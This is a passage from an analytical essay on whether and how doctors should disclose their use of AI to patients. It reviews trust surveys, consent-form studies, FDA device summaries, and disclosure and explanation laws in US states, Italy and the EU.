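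The comparison with doctors who never use AI exaggerates what a doctor loses by disclosing that she uses it, since her realistic alternative is to say nothing. Some participants may have been responding to the promise of an AI-free practice. But an earlier experiment by Reis, with 1,276 US adults, compared doctors who used AI with doctors whose advertisements did not mention it. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them, according to Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Doctors Who Use AI Perceived Less Favorably, Survey Suggests* (2025).

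Hatherley can no longer say that there is no evidence of such avoidance, but the evidence comes from people choosing a family doctor from an advertisement, with almost nothing else to go on. The man with prostate cancer has already met his doctor, heard a diagnosis and received advice, so he would give up much more by leaving. The participants belonged to an online panel and had relatively positive attitudes to AI, so other people might react more strongly. In an unplanned analysis, the penalty was larger among people under 45, so it may not disappear as a generation more familiar with AI grows older.

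### People who already have a doctor's advice

In Germany, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues asked people to imagine four visits to an eye doctor (*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, 2026). In the first of two experiments, with 489 participants, some read that AI had highlighted features in the images of their eyes, and others read that it had also suggested a diagnosis. The suggested diagnosis lowered trust in the doctor's decisions from 5.37 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale. Willingness to follow the advice fell only from 5.62 to 5.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment with 570 people gave similar results. People may trust a decision somewhat less and still go along with it, perhaps because it is hard to refuse a doctor's advice.

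Studies of men with prostate disease also suggest that unease seldom leads to outright refusal. *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* reports the views of 130 patients on AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer from tissue samples. About 44 percent would be comfortable with a clinically approved system without knowing more, and 51 percent wanted access to more information. Only five patients, or 4 percent, would not want AI no matter what they were told about it.

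*Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* reports that men on active surveillance, the alternative to surgery in the prostate case, trusted their urologists more than AI, but few would have disregarded its recommendation. Several would have accepted unconfirmed AI advice to continue surveillance, but none would have accepted unconfirmed advice to start treatment.

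This suggests that the man in the prostate case, on learning where the advice came from, would want someone to check it before he agreed to the operation or refused it. A survey that offers only "accept" and "refuse" misses this response, which may be the most useful effect of telling him. If a second doctor also recommends surgery, he has better reason to have it, and if she does not, he learns that the choice is closer than he thought.

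### Interviews with prostate patients in Liège

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 men with localised prostate cancer at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. The survey described a hypothetical tool that would use blood tests, medical history and MRI scans to assess whether someone needs a biopsy. About 71 percent agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45 percent wanted such a tool in their own care. Another 45 percent were uncertain and 10 percent were unwilling.

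The 28 men who were uncertain or unwilling then rated their concerns. About half were highly concerned about losing human contact, and nearly as many about who would be responsible for mistakes. More rated misdiagnosis as a moderate concern than as a high one. A low error rate might therefore do little to reassure them.

The researchers also interviewed 16 patients and 11 doctors. One patient saw no benefit in hearing about the AI: "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." He compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools he doesn't ask about either. Another patient said he would prefer to know, because he would then understand that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A third wanted patients to be able to accept or refuse an intervention depending on whether AI was involved.

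The plumber comparison is sensible as long as the doctor judges the tool's output, and the patients in these interviews insisted that a doctor must remain responsible. It is less apt if the doctor accepts the output without judging it. A man whose prostate has been removed also cannot tell whether he needed the operation, while a plumber's customer can see whether the tap still drips.

The doctors disagreed about disclosure too. Some thought that respect for patients' autonomy required it, especially when AI contributed to a decision. A radiologist feared that it would make reports confusing, and others expected it to cause needless anxiety when software flagged harmless findings. The study shows that men with the same disease can want opposite things from their doctors, but it had too few participants, and all its patients came from one hospital, so it cannot show how common each view is.

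### Reasons or error rates

In Liège, patients mostly wondered where the system's information came from and how it arrived at a diagnosis, while doctors asked about error rates, false positives and validation. A much larger survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), seems to confirm that patients care more about reasons. It covered 13,806 patients in 43 countries during 2023. Of those who answered the relevant question, 70.2 percent preferred a highly accurate AI whose decisions they could follow to a more accurate one whose decisions they could not.

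But the question did not specify how much accuracy patients would give up. Someone might give up one correct diagnosis in a thousand for a clear explanation, but not one in ten. Patients also had no reason to suspect that an explanation might be false, although experiments have shown that heat maps and written reasoning can misrepresent how an AI system reached its output. Presumably fewer patients would have chosen the explanation if they had been told that it might be plausible but untrue.

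*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes other studies, whose results conflict. Dermatology patients gave explainability more weight in their choices than accuracy, 26.6 percent compared with 20.6 percent. In British citizens' juries, where ordinary people deliberate on a question, 86 to 92 percent preferred the more accurate system for health care when they had to choose between accuracy and explainability, but they preferred the more explainable one in areas such as criminal justice. That difference makes sense, since a defendant like Loomis needs to know the reasons for a score to contest it, while a patient mainly wants the right treatment.

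About half of the German patients in the focus groups described in *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* did not mind an opaque system if it had been proven to perform better, but the other half did. Participants also wanted to know how accurate the system was and what kinds of data it had been trained on. The patients in the prostate tissue survey likewise cared more about how the system had been tested and how it compared with a pathologist than about how it had been developed.

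Performance evidence thus has support even among people who also want reasons, and a doctor can give it honestly even when the system is opaque. She can say who tested the system, on which patients, and how often it was wrong. For patients who still want reasons, the doctor can only say that she doesn't have them.

### A fact that interests most patients and changes few decisions

These measures can differ widely, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a doctor advises 1,000 men to have their prostates removed, and researchers test how the men respond to each of four facts.

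| What the doctor tells them | Want to hear it | Feel uneasy | Decide differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software booked the appointment | 600 | 50 | 0 |
| Software helped to choose the treatment | 800 | 500 | 50 |
| The operation may cause incontinence | 950 | 700 | 100 |
| The software recommends surgery too readily for men like them | 900 | 700 | 300 |

Eighty percent of the men want to know that software helped to choose the treatment, but only 5 percent change their decision. A headline that gave only one of these figures would make the software's role look either decisive or trivial.

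The third row is a reason not to dismiss the 5 percent. Only 10 percent of the men change their minds on hearing about incontinence, yet no court would let a surgeon leave it out. A fact can be material even if most patients would make the same decision without it. Patients weigh many facts that do not change their decisions, and a man who goes ahead may still prepare for the risk or choose his surgeon more carefully.

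Comparing totals can also underestimate how many men change their minds. Suppose 700 of the men would have agreed to surgery without hearing about the software. After hearing about it, 35 of them refuse, while 15 who would have refused now agree because they find the software reassuring. The total falls by only 20, to 680, although 50 men have changed their decisions. To find all 50, a hospital would have to ask each man for his decision before and after telling him about the software.

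### What each legal test would count

Under the professional standard, patients' answers hardly matter, because a doctor's duty to disclose depends on what doctors customarily disclose. The relevant survey would be one of doctors. A doctor could have no duty to mention something even if 95 percent of patients wanted to hear it.

None of the usual survey questions exactly matches the reasonable-patient standard. A fact can meet the standard even if it would not have changed the patient's decision, but a wish to know it is not enough, or doctors would have to discuss scheduling software. The best evidence would come from asking people whether they would consider a fact in deciding, and how much weight they would give it. Even then, because the standard concerns a reasonable patient rather than an average one, a court could disregard a common reaction that it thought was mere prejudice.

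Findley's version of the test directly counts changed decisions. The experiments by Reis and colleagues partly support her prediction, but they measured whether people intended to book with another doctor, which is different from refusing treatment. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical visits for a rash, and warns that such preferences might not match real-life behavior.

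Survey percentages help least with the part of the Australian and British test that concerns the particular patient. A doctor treating the Liège patient with the plumber would have little reason to think he cared about her software, but if she were treating the man who said he would prefer to know, she could no longer claim to be unaware of his preference. A national survey cannot show her which view her own patient holds, but she can ask him.

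Whether disclosure changes a patient's decision matters most when he has to prove causation. In the invented example, 950 of the 1,000 men do not change their decision, so an American jury would seldom find that a prudent man would have refused surgery because software had helped to choose it. The patient would have a much better case with the software that recommends surgery too readily. In England or Australia, he would have to show that he himself would have decided differently.

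### Whether lower trust means that patients have been misled

A doctor who has read about the AI-use penalty might argue that disclosure misleads patients. Readers of the advertisements learned nothing about the software's quality, so their lower opinion of the doctor's competence could not have reflected it. Their opinion may also have been wrong, since doctors with a language model scored far higher than doctors without one in one of the trials in Pakistan. A patient who avoids a doctor for using such a tool, or ignores the doctor's treatment plan, could get worse care.

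But some of the distrust reflects a real danger. In their second experiment, Schaffernak and colleagues also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. If she saw it together with the images, participants trusted her less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features. This gap disappeared if she formed her own opinion first. Participants wrote that they worried about wrong output biasing the doctor. In the mammogram experiment, wrong output did bias radiologists, including very experienced ones.

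Clinicians react this way too. Medical Economics (2025) describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians rated a colleague's skill and competence lower when the colleague appeared to rely on generative AI for a treatment decision. The effect was strongest when the colleague relied mainly on AI to make the decision and weaker when the colleague used it only to verify one. Clinicians can share a prejudice with their patients, but like the German participants, they distinguished between a doctor who uses AI to check her judgement and one who uses AI to replace it.

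A fall in trust therefore does not by itself prove that the use of AI is material or that mentioning it misleads. Researchers could learn more by also telling people how the doctor uses the system and how accurate she is with it. If trust recovered when the evidence was good and stayed low when it was poor, the statement "I use AI" would have misled people by being incomplete, and doctors should add the missing facts. If trust stayed equally low whatever the evidence, prejudice would be a more likely explanation, though some patients may value a human decision for its own sake.

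The wording and setting of a disclosure can also reduce the penalty. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, telling patients about AI did not greatly reduce their satisfaction with the messages. They most liked the shortest notice, which stated that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". But a notice can please patients because it tells them little, and few readers would gather from this one that software had written the draft.

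Disclosure can also mislead patients by raising their trust. Researchers at Penn State had 135 US adults talk about stress with a chatbot that played a human doctor and asked an AI system for a second opinion. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports that participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. The man with prostate cancer would probably feel reassured if his doctor and the software both favoured surgery. But if she had seen the software's recommendation before making up her mind, he would be counting one opinion twice, and she would have to tell him so.

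## Records of what patients and doctors are told in practice

Most conversations between doctors and patients leave no record, so researchers studying what patients are told about AI have to rely mainly on documents. Many of these come from medical research, where volunteers usually sign a consent form and some research teams publish theirs. In *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 consent forms from studies involving AI in 32 medical fields. They took the forms from ClinicalTrials.gov, which they describe as the only trial registry that makes such forms public.

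The researchers found that 66 of the forms, or 58 percent, did not disclose the type of AI or its use. Twenty-one forms, or 18.4 percent, mentioned no risks, and another 42 stated that there were no additional risks. Only three mentioned technical or operational risks, though 21 mentioned clinical risks, and some of those may have meant a wrong diagnosis. By contrast, 101 forms described possible benefits.

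*Decoding Informed Consent* (Ramos, 2026), a post on the publisher's blog, describes the 58 percent as forms that did not disclose the AI system's role. These forms may only have failed to name the AI method, such as machine learning or deep learning, because Su and colleagues report the same 66 forms when they compare how forms and registry entries describe the method. A form could have explained that a computer program would examine the volunteer's scan and show its answer to the doctor, and still have been counted among the 66 because it named no method. Volunteers hardly need the name of the method. It is more troubling that only 30 percent of the registry entries left it out, because this means some research teams told the registry more about their AI than they told the volunteers.

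Su and colleagues also measured how hard the forms were to read. They set a limit of 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes' reading, and required a score below 13 on the SMOG index, where 13 is the lowest college reading level. Only 16 forms met both conditions. Most of the forms were short enough but too difficult, and those for riskier studies were no easier to read.

The SMOG index depends on how many words of three or more syllables a text has per sentence, and a text that averages about three scores 13. The phrase "artificial intelligence algorithm" has three such words, while "the weights of a neural net" has none but would puzzle far more people. A good score is therefore weak evidence that volunteers understood a form, and Su and colleagues did not test their understanding. Only one form had a picture explaining what the AI did.

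### Why research forms may differ from ordinary care

An ethics committee normally reviews a research consent form before the study begins, and the researchers are often studying the AI itself. They therefore have more reason to describe it than a surgeon has to describe software she consulted. If research forms often leave out the AI, ordinary surgical consent forms probably mention it less.

The missing risks are harder to interpret because in some studies AI only analyses data that researchers have collected and never affects the volunteer's treatment. Su and colleagues rated 62 of the 114 studies as low risk. A statement that the AI adds no risk might be true on the form for such a study, but it would mislead the man with prostate cancer, whose doctor acted on the AI's output. The registry's copies may also differ from the forms that volunteers signed, and staff may have explained more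 in person.

### Why 81 percent of doctors and 16 percent of patients can both be right

The best evidence of how widely doctors use AI in ordinary care is their own reports. According to the American Medical Association (AMA) press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 81 percent of physicians use AI in their practices. In the full survey report, the AMA describes this figure more loosely, as "any awareness or use". Of the 1,342 doctors who answered the question, 72 percent named at least one use, and 9 percent were unsure which uses their practice offered.

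According to the press release, 81 percent is more than double the 2023 figure of 38 percent, but the 2023 questionnaire had no option for doctors who were uncertain. The share who named at least one use nearly doubled, from 38 to 72 percent, but the list of uses had also grown. The most common use in 2026, at 39 percent, was summarising medical research and standards of care. Only 17 percent used AI to assist with diagnosis.

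The AMA's 81 percent and the 16 percent of patients in the Pew survey count different things, so the gap between them does not measure how much doctors keep from their patients. The AMA survey counts a doctor as a user whether she uses AI for every patient or hardly any. If the 17 percent who use it for diagnosis did so for one patient in ten, and all doctors saw the same number of patients, AI would assist with diagnosis for 1.7 percent of patients seen. Many patients who say that AI has played no part in their care could therefore be right.

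There are other reasons to think that patients underestimate their contact with AI. If AI plays a part in one visit in ten, at random, a patient who has made ten visits has about a 65 percent chance of having encountered it. Hospitals also use AI that no individual doctor chose. Ashoo cites federal data showing that 71 percent of hospitals had predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024. To find out how often doctors stay silent, a hospital could compare its software logs for particular visits with what those patients say they were told.

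### What makers publish for doctors

A doctor who wants to tell her patient how well an AI system works needs figures. When FDA clears an AI device, it publishes a summary of the device's intended use and supporting evidence. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined these summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

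Two other reviews looked beyond the FDA. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of 20 products approved in Japan. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products.

| Documents | Describe the patients tested | Give results for subgroups |
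|---|---|---|
| 691 FDA summaries, 1995–2023 | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| 1,105 FDA summaries, 2021–2025 | – | at most about 12% |
| 168 FDA summaries, 2024 | 15.5% (race or ethnicity) | – |
| 20 Japanese package inserts | none completely | none by age, sex or ethnicity |
| 545 studies of radiology products | 72% (age, sex or race) | 15% |

Salih and colleagues report that 25 percent of summaries had evidence on fairness, mostly subgroup results but also steps to reduce bias. That figure excludes 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence. Across all 1,105 summaries, the share is about 12 percent. With the same exclusion, they report that a quarter of summaries had no evidence on any of six aspects of trustworthiness, such as fairness and robustness. Across all the summaries, that share is about 65 percent.

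Reporting on subgroups has improved. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 2.5 percent of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3 percent of later ones, and Salih and colleagues found a further rise up to 2025. But Lin and colleagues also found that the share of summaries with safety assessment results fell from 37 percent for devices cleared before 2021 to 13 percent for later ones.

Basic accuracy figures are also scarce. Only 24 percent of the summaries that Lin and colleagues read included the device's sensitivity, and 22 percent included its specificity. Without both, a doctor cannot work out how often a positive result is right. Any risk to health was mentioned in 6.1 percent of the summaries, and errors by the algorithm in 4.2 percent. Some faults emerged only after the devices were on sale. By November 2024, 40 of the devices had been recalled a total of 113 times, and three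 quarters of the recalls were for software problems. One device had missed enough disease to delay diagnosis and treatment.

The route to market partly explains these gaps. Nearly 97 percent of the devices in Lin's sample reached the market because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which does not always require new clinical evidence. Six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported outcomes for patients. Only 18 of Salih's 1,105 summaries described any method of explaining outputs, usually by highlighting parts of an image. For many AI devices, the public summary therefore gives a doctor neither reasons for the device's outputs nor its error rates.

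A figure missing from a summary may still exist. The maker may have given it to FDA privately, printed it in the manual or shown it to the hospital. Medical journals could also supply it, and when the AMA survey asked doctors what evidence they look for before using an AI tool, they chose peer-reviewed research most often. But Lin and colleagues found such research for only 39 percent of devices. In the radiology studies, researchers had often counted patients by age, sex or race without reporting how well the product worked for each group. They could probably have calculated those results from data they already had.

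Three of the 20 Japanese inserts gave results for different makes of scanner. One system detected 65 percent of lung nodules on GE machines and 69 percent on Canon machines, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the make. Simple figures like these can be useful because a doctor only has to find out which scanner her hospital owns to apply them.

*The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* points out that a summary may include good subgroup figures without making clear who must deal with a harm or how a patient could challenge a decision.

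### Doctors and patient advocates disagree

Some doctors would hesitate to mention AI even if they had good figures to give patients. For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026) held three online focus groups at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. The 19 participants included clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates. The advocates and ethicists generally wanted doctors to tell patients about AI, especially when it contributed to a diagnosis or treatment plan, and one advocate asked for informed consent in plain language. Physicians worried that disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to their own paperwork. One provider expected to spend most of the time with patients explaining AI tools.

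A bioinformatician in the group asked whether a surgeon should also need permission to use a particular type of suture. This is a good argument against letting patients veto every tool, but a surgeon can tell a patient which suture she will use without letting him choose it. Some participants proposed the same approach for AI, informing patients without offering them an opt-out.

One provider said that some models had no apparent way for a doctor to turn them off, and wondered whether a patient who objected to AI could then receive care at all. A doctor who cannot switch the software off cannot offer a consultation without it, so only the hospital or the vendor can give the patient that choice.

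Only two patient advocates took part in the study, both in the same group of eight, which also included two clinicians. It is useful for the arguments participants made, but not for estimating how many doctors or patients agree with them. Doctors in the much larger AMA survey ranked clear rules on liability first among seven regulatory measures and disclosure to patients last, just behind patient consent. But the question was which measures would make doctors trust and adopt AI, so a doctor could believe that patients deserve to know and still rank disclosure low because it would not make a tool more trustworthy.

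Doctors can sound much more favourable to openness when asked about it directly. For *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, Weir, Stroud and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors at one American health system, who stressed that it is important to tell patients about AI tools. However, they were discussing hypothetical cases, in which an explanation takes no time from a busy clinic.

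*Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) presents a debate on a question hospital leaders were still arguing about in September 2026. The participants are the chief health information officer of Mass General Brigham, a large Boston hospital system; the chief executive of the health company K Health; and a cardiologist from ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds medical research.

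### What a patient understands from a notice

Doctors at UC San Diego Health can have AI draft their replies to patients' online messages. These replies include a notice that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that the named doctor reviewed and edited it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*. Members of the committee that oversees AI there questioned whether the notice was necessary, since doctors already use other shortcuts and the notice might worry patients, but they concluded that it was.

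An auditor could count these notices and confirm that patients received them. The auditor would still not know whether a patient realised that AI had drafted the medical advice or thought a computer had only filled in his name and the date, or how carefully the doctor had checked the draft. The hospital could learn something about her checking by comparing drafts with the messages she sent, but it would have to ask patients what they understood.

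Likewise, if the man with prostate cancer had signed a form that mentioned the software, his signature would be good evidence that he had a chance to read about it. His doctor could test his understanding by asking him to describe, in his own words, what the software had contributed and what she had decided herself. He might answer that she and the software had each examined his case and reached the same conclusion. If she had instead adopted the software's conclusion, he would have misunderstood whose advice he was following, even if every sentence on the form was true.

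## Disclosure and explanation laws in force

Some places now legally require doctors to tell patients at least that AI is being used in their care, although a sentence about software on a consent form can leave a patient mistaken about whose advice he is following. In the United States, most of these laws are state laws because there is no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that governors had signed 33 of them by the end of July.

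Depending on the law, a doctor may have to tell a patient that she uses AI, ask for his agreement, or explain a result to him, and a developer may have to give information to her hospital. A doctor who does not understand the system can still tell a patient that she uses it, but she cannot explain how it reached its result.

### Notice that AI is involved

California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, covers messages about patients' health that generative AI produces for them. Under the text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), the clinic must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay on the screen during an online chat, and come at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills need no notice.

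The clinic can also leave out the notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption makes sense for a draft about how to take a tablet, because a doctor who reads it can correct a wrong dose. But if the draft tells a patient that software found his eye scan normal, a primary care doctor can check that the letter matches the software's result, but not that the result is right. The exemption covers both messages, and the law does not define how careful the review must be. UC San Diego Health does more than AB 3030 requires by adding a notice to drafts that its doctors have reviewed and edited.

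AB 3030 would not help the man with prostate cancer, because the software advised his doctor and she spoke to him herself. California's Medical Practice Act does not require her to notify patients about AI either, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

Texas law does cover his case. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients. These purposes include recommendations on treatment based on a patient's medical record. A Texas doctor would therefore have to mention the software even if she had decided on surgery before she looked at its output, although *Canterbury* would probably not require her to.

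As the National Law Review points out, the law does not specify what the notice must contain or whether it must be in writing. It also sets no deadline. A doctor might comply by telling every new patient that she uses AI in her practice, but that would not tell this man that software had chosen his operation.

The Texas Legislature first considered a bill that would have required practitioners to review all information from an AI to ensure its accuracy. A primary care doctor could not have done this with IDx-DR, because she cannot read the retinal image it analyzes. The final version requires her to review records created with AI in a way that is consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. She can probably do that, but a record that meets those standards can still contain a wrong diagnosis.

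A second Texas law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026, and lawyers and doctors read it differently. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a provider must notify patients if AI "is used in relation to health care service or treatment". But the notice must say that the patient "is interacting with" an AI system, and the man with prostate cancer interacted only with his doctor. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) thinks providers must disclose any AI they use in diagnosis or treatment, so that patients can decide whether to go elsewhere. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes a narrower duty to notify patients who interact with the AI themselves.

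The broad reading fits the words that trigger the duty, but the description of the notice fits the narrow one. The difference hardly matters in the prostate case, because SB 1188 applies either way. It could matter for software that selects patients for extra care, because that selection may not count as diagnosis.

Neither law gives patients much of a remedy. Under HB 149, patients cannot sue, the attorney general must give a provider 60 days to correct a violation before going to court, and the provider may give the notice through a hyperlink. Under SB 1188, the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing one. The laws may have more effect indirectly. In a state that uses the professional standard, a patient has to show that reasonable doctors disclose their use of AI, which is easier to prove if a statute makes them do so routinely.

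Italy gives patients a broader right to disclosure. Article 7 of Law 132/2025 requires that patients be told whenever AI is used in their care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026). Article 7 also leaves the medical decision to the doctor. An Italian patient in the prostate case would have a right to know that the software was used, but again not how it reached its recommendation or how often it is wrong.

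The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include most AI in medical devices and the systems listed in Annex III, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. EU legislators have since postponed many of the rules. The dates in the table come from Santangelo and colleagues, except the practical starting date for Article 86, which is inferred from their dates.

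| Article | What it requires | Annex III systems | AI in medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers tell hospitals how to interpret and use the output | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Developers design systems that people can oversee | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Hospitals assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep its logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
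| 50 | Developers make sure people know when they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Hospitals explain the AI's role in a decision to the person affected | Probably 2 December 2027 | Not covered, unless also in Annex III |

Of these provisions, only Article 50 already applies. It helps a patient who talks to a chatbot, but not a patient whose doctor consults software in her office.

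To give any of these notices, a doctor needs to know only that she is using AI. She may not know even that, since some doctors in the AMA survey were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. A hospital that buys AI as part of its record system is better placed to write the notice than the doctor who must give it.

### Consent to a particular tool

Illinois set a higher standard in August 2025, but only for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bans using AI to provide therapy, as HeplerBroom's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services* explains. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative and supplementary tasks involving a client's information if the client gives informed consent.

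Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont now ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). A ban makes consent irrelevant, because patients cannot choose the chatbot however well they understand it. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026), a guide to state rules on AI use, patient consent and bias, includes Rhode Island and California.

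Travis Gilly of the Real Safety AI Foundation argues that Illinois defined consent well but exempted the doctors whom most patients see. According to the abstract of Gilly's paper, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the professional must disclose the specific tool and its specific purpose, and a line about AI among unrelated material on a general intake form does not count as consent. But legislators left physicians out of the definition that triggers these duties, so a psychiatric nurse needs consent to use a tool that a psychiatrist can use without it.

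Gilly thinks legislators made this exemption knowingly, since they had just written the standard. KevinMD's *Illinois new AI therapy ban has a loophole* (2025) connects the exemption with ambient listening, in which software records a consultation and summarises it for the notes. The law requires written consent for these recordings. If legislators wanted to spare doctors this paperwork, that would explain the exemption but not justify it, because a recording of someone's psychiatric history is just as sensitive when a doctor makes it.

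According to Gilly, no other law fills the gap. Federal privacy rules do not require consent when a provider uses records for "health care operations", and common-law disclosure duties depend on what a hypothetical patient would want to know. A patient with a stigmatised diagnosis may have much more reason than that hypothetical patient to care who receives the recording.

Gilly's best evidence is that patients' consent to AI note-taking falls from 81.6 to 55.3 percent when they hear what the tool is, where the audio goes and which companies are involved. The contents of a notice can therefore greatly affect whether patients consent, and a patient who agrees to "the use of AI" may not have agreed to a particular use of it. The figures concern privacy and commercial interests, so they don't show how many patients would refuse diagnostic software if they knew its error rate.

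Gilly also tests the laws of Illinois, Texas and California against five questions a disclosure should answer, and finds that none covers all five. Texas allows its public hospitals to use the kind of boilerplate that Illinois rejects.

The Illinois standard, as Gilly describes it, requires a therapist to know which product she is using and why, but not how it works. That makes the standard practical for opaque systems, but a client could give valid consent under it without being told how often the tool makes mistakes.

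Lawyers have similar guidance from the American Bar Association, the main national association of US lawyers. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises them to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a generative AI tool that learns from user input. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers do not otherwise have to mention every use of AI, but they should answer truthfully if a client asks and consult the client if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. The opinion is advisory, and each state decides which rules bind its lawyers.

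According to the opinion, a client would reasonably want to know whether his lawyer is using her own judgement or deferring to the tool. If doctors followed the same rule in the prostate case, a doctor who recommended surgery only because the software did would have to say so, while one who consulted it after making up her mind might not have to.

The Bar Association expects the lawyer to understand the tool's abilities and limits reasonably well and to check its output as the task requires. She can often check it directly, for example by looking up a case the software cites to see whether it exists. But if the software predicts that her client has a 70 percent chance of winning at trial, she would need to know how often such predictions had been right in similar cases. Her client may rely on that number when deciding whether to settle.

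### An explanation for the patient

Of the laws described here, only Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

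But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III. AI in medical devices is high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 does not cover it unless the system is also on that list. Under Article 86, a patient who waited for hours because software ranked his case as less urgent could ask the hospital for an explanation, but the man who lost his prostate on a computer's recommendation could not. He might instead try the GDPR and the EU court's rulings on automated decisions, although Santangelo and colleagues note that the GDPR's rule may not apply if a clinician was meaningfully involved in the decision.

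Where Article 86 does apply, the hospital can partly comply even if nobody can explain the computation. It can truthfully say that the software ranked the patient as low priority and that a nurse accepted the ranking without examining him. That may be the most useful fact for him if he wants to complain. The "main elements" of the decision are harder to explain, because the hospital may have only a post-hoc explanation from the developer and no way to tell whether it is accurate.

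An injured patient may get more help from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Santangelo and colleagues explain that courts can order the disclosure of evidence and can presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the injury, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult for the patient to prove. The maker of an opaque system would then bear some of the burden its opacity creates. The directive does nothing for the patient's consent because it helps only after an injury.

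### Information for the hospital

A doctor who has to inform her patient needs a source of information herself. California will soon require developers to supply some of it. GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) reproduces a law, signed on 30 September 2026, on AI systems that support decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. If a system has a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of harming people because of characteristics such as race or sex, its developer must tell the hospital or clinic:

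- what the system is for, what it produces, and its known or foreseeable risks
- what kinds of data trained it, and how well they represent different groups where that information exists
- how the developer evaluated its performance, its limits and its efforts to reduce bias
- how to use and monitor it

The law firm Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome this because developers are generally unwilling to provide such documentation. It would help with hidden bias of the kind Obermeyer found. Hospitals must also monitor these systems regularly and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of bias.

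The law still leaves gaps. A developer has to disclose how it evaluated the system, but may be able to do so without giving the error rates. The information goes to the hospital or clinic, and the law does not require anyone to pass it on to the doctor or the patient. In the West Yellowstone case, the warning about the polio vaccine reached the pharmacist, who did not read it. Documentation about AI could similarly get no further than a purchasing department.

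The April 2026 version of another California bill, AB 2575, would have entitled each health professional to a written notice explaining how an employer's AI tool works, its limits and its data (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Legislators removed the notice from the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed the bill on 30 September (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026).

A 2024 federal rule required companies that sell certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply with it, including the tools' purpose, training data and performance. The health department proposed removing these requirements in December 2025, so hospitals cannot count on continuing to receive this information.

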